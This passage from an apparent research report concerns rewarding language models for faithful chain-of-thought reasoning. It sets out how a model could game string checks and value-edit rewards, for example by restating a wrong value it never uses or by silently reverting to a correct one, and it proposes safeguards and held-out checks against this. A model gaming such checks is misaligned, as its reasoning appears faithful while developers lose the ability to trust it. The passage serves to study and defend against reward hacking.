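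These methods remove the incentive to exploit a particular dependence score, but they don't solve the labeler's problem, because they encourage information to pass through the chain as a whole without requiring later steps to use earlier ones. For example, a model that writes 12 × 7 = 82 and then silently computes with 84 still gets its answer from the chain.

### Needless restatement under a string check

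Rewarding a model for passing a string check would encourage it to repeat values it doesn't need. After "12 × 7 = 82", for example, the model could write "82 + 0 = 82" and then carry on with 84. The wrong value reappears as an operand in a correct line of arithmetic, so the first step passes the check even though nothing after that line relies on it.

The check would lose its advantage if the model learned to repeat every value. In the earlier example with invented rates, a right answer together with a reappearing value had a likelihood ratio of 36. If the model repeated every value in 95% of its continuations, the ratio would fall to 0.95/(0.5 × 0.95), or 2, which is no better than the right answer alone.

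No published study appears to have trained a model against a string check, so how quickly this would happen is unknown. In the closest measured case, Rahman and colleagues observed a model splitting its steps, which also added text only to raise its score. But Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found that copying the question did not explain their gains in sufficiency, so a model doesn't always use the easiest way to raise its score.

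*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has a design that could settle the question. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scores every rollout, so any gap between their scores is visible throughout training. Researchers could train a model against a string check in the same way, using the iGSM word problems, where the correct dependencies are known.

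### Safeguards

A reward based on value edits should require a particular result, not just a changed answer. The table compares the two rules after an edit from 84 to 94:

| Continuation | Answer | Reward for any change | Reward for the predicted answer or an open repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 94 | 109 | 1 | 1 |
| Openly corrects 94 to 84 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Silently returns to 84 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
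| Makes an unrelated mistake | 94 | 1 | 0 |

The stricter rule doesn't penalize self-correction or reward confusion. But a model could still earn the full reward by objecting to every value, so the developer also has to run the check on unedited steps and reduce the reward when the model objects to a correct value. No study in this report trained a model with this rule.

Developers also need checks that aren't part of the reward. Swaroop and colleagues used two, one that cut the chain short and one that replaced a step but kept the later ones. Both scores rose on every model and dataset. This is some evidence that the models hadn't merely adapted to the test used in training. But that test and the two additional checks all measure how far a disruption lowers the probability of the original answer, so a model that had only become easier to confuse could do well on all three.

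A held-out check is therefore more useful if the suspected trick would lower its score. For an error-insertion reward, one could measure how often the model reports planted errors. For a truncation reward, one could measure how long the chains are and whether they derive the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues found the problems in *CRoS* because they measured these and other properties separately from the rewards.

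Held-out scores can also show when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external medical benchmark to compare a model trained with a weak verifier to one trained with a strong verifier. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the training reward did not show. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

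For step labels, the simplest protection is to keep the completer fixed and never train it against the check that filters its rollouts. If a verifier trained on the filtered labels is later used as a reward, the developer should regularly have people or a different kind of check label a sample of steps from the model trained on that reward, because that model may make errors that were rare in the data originally filtered.
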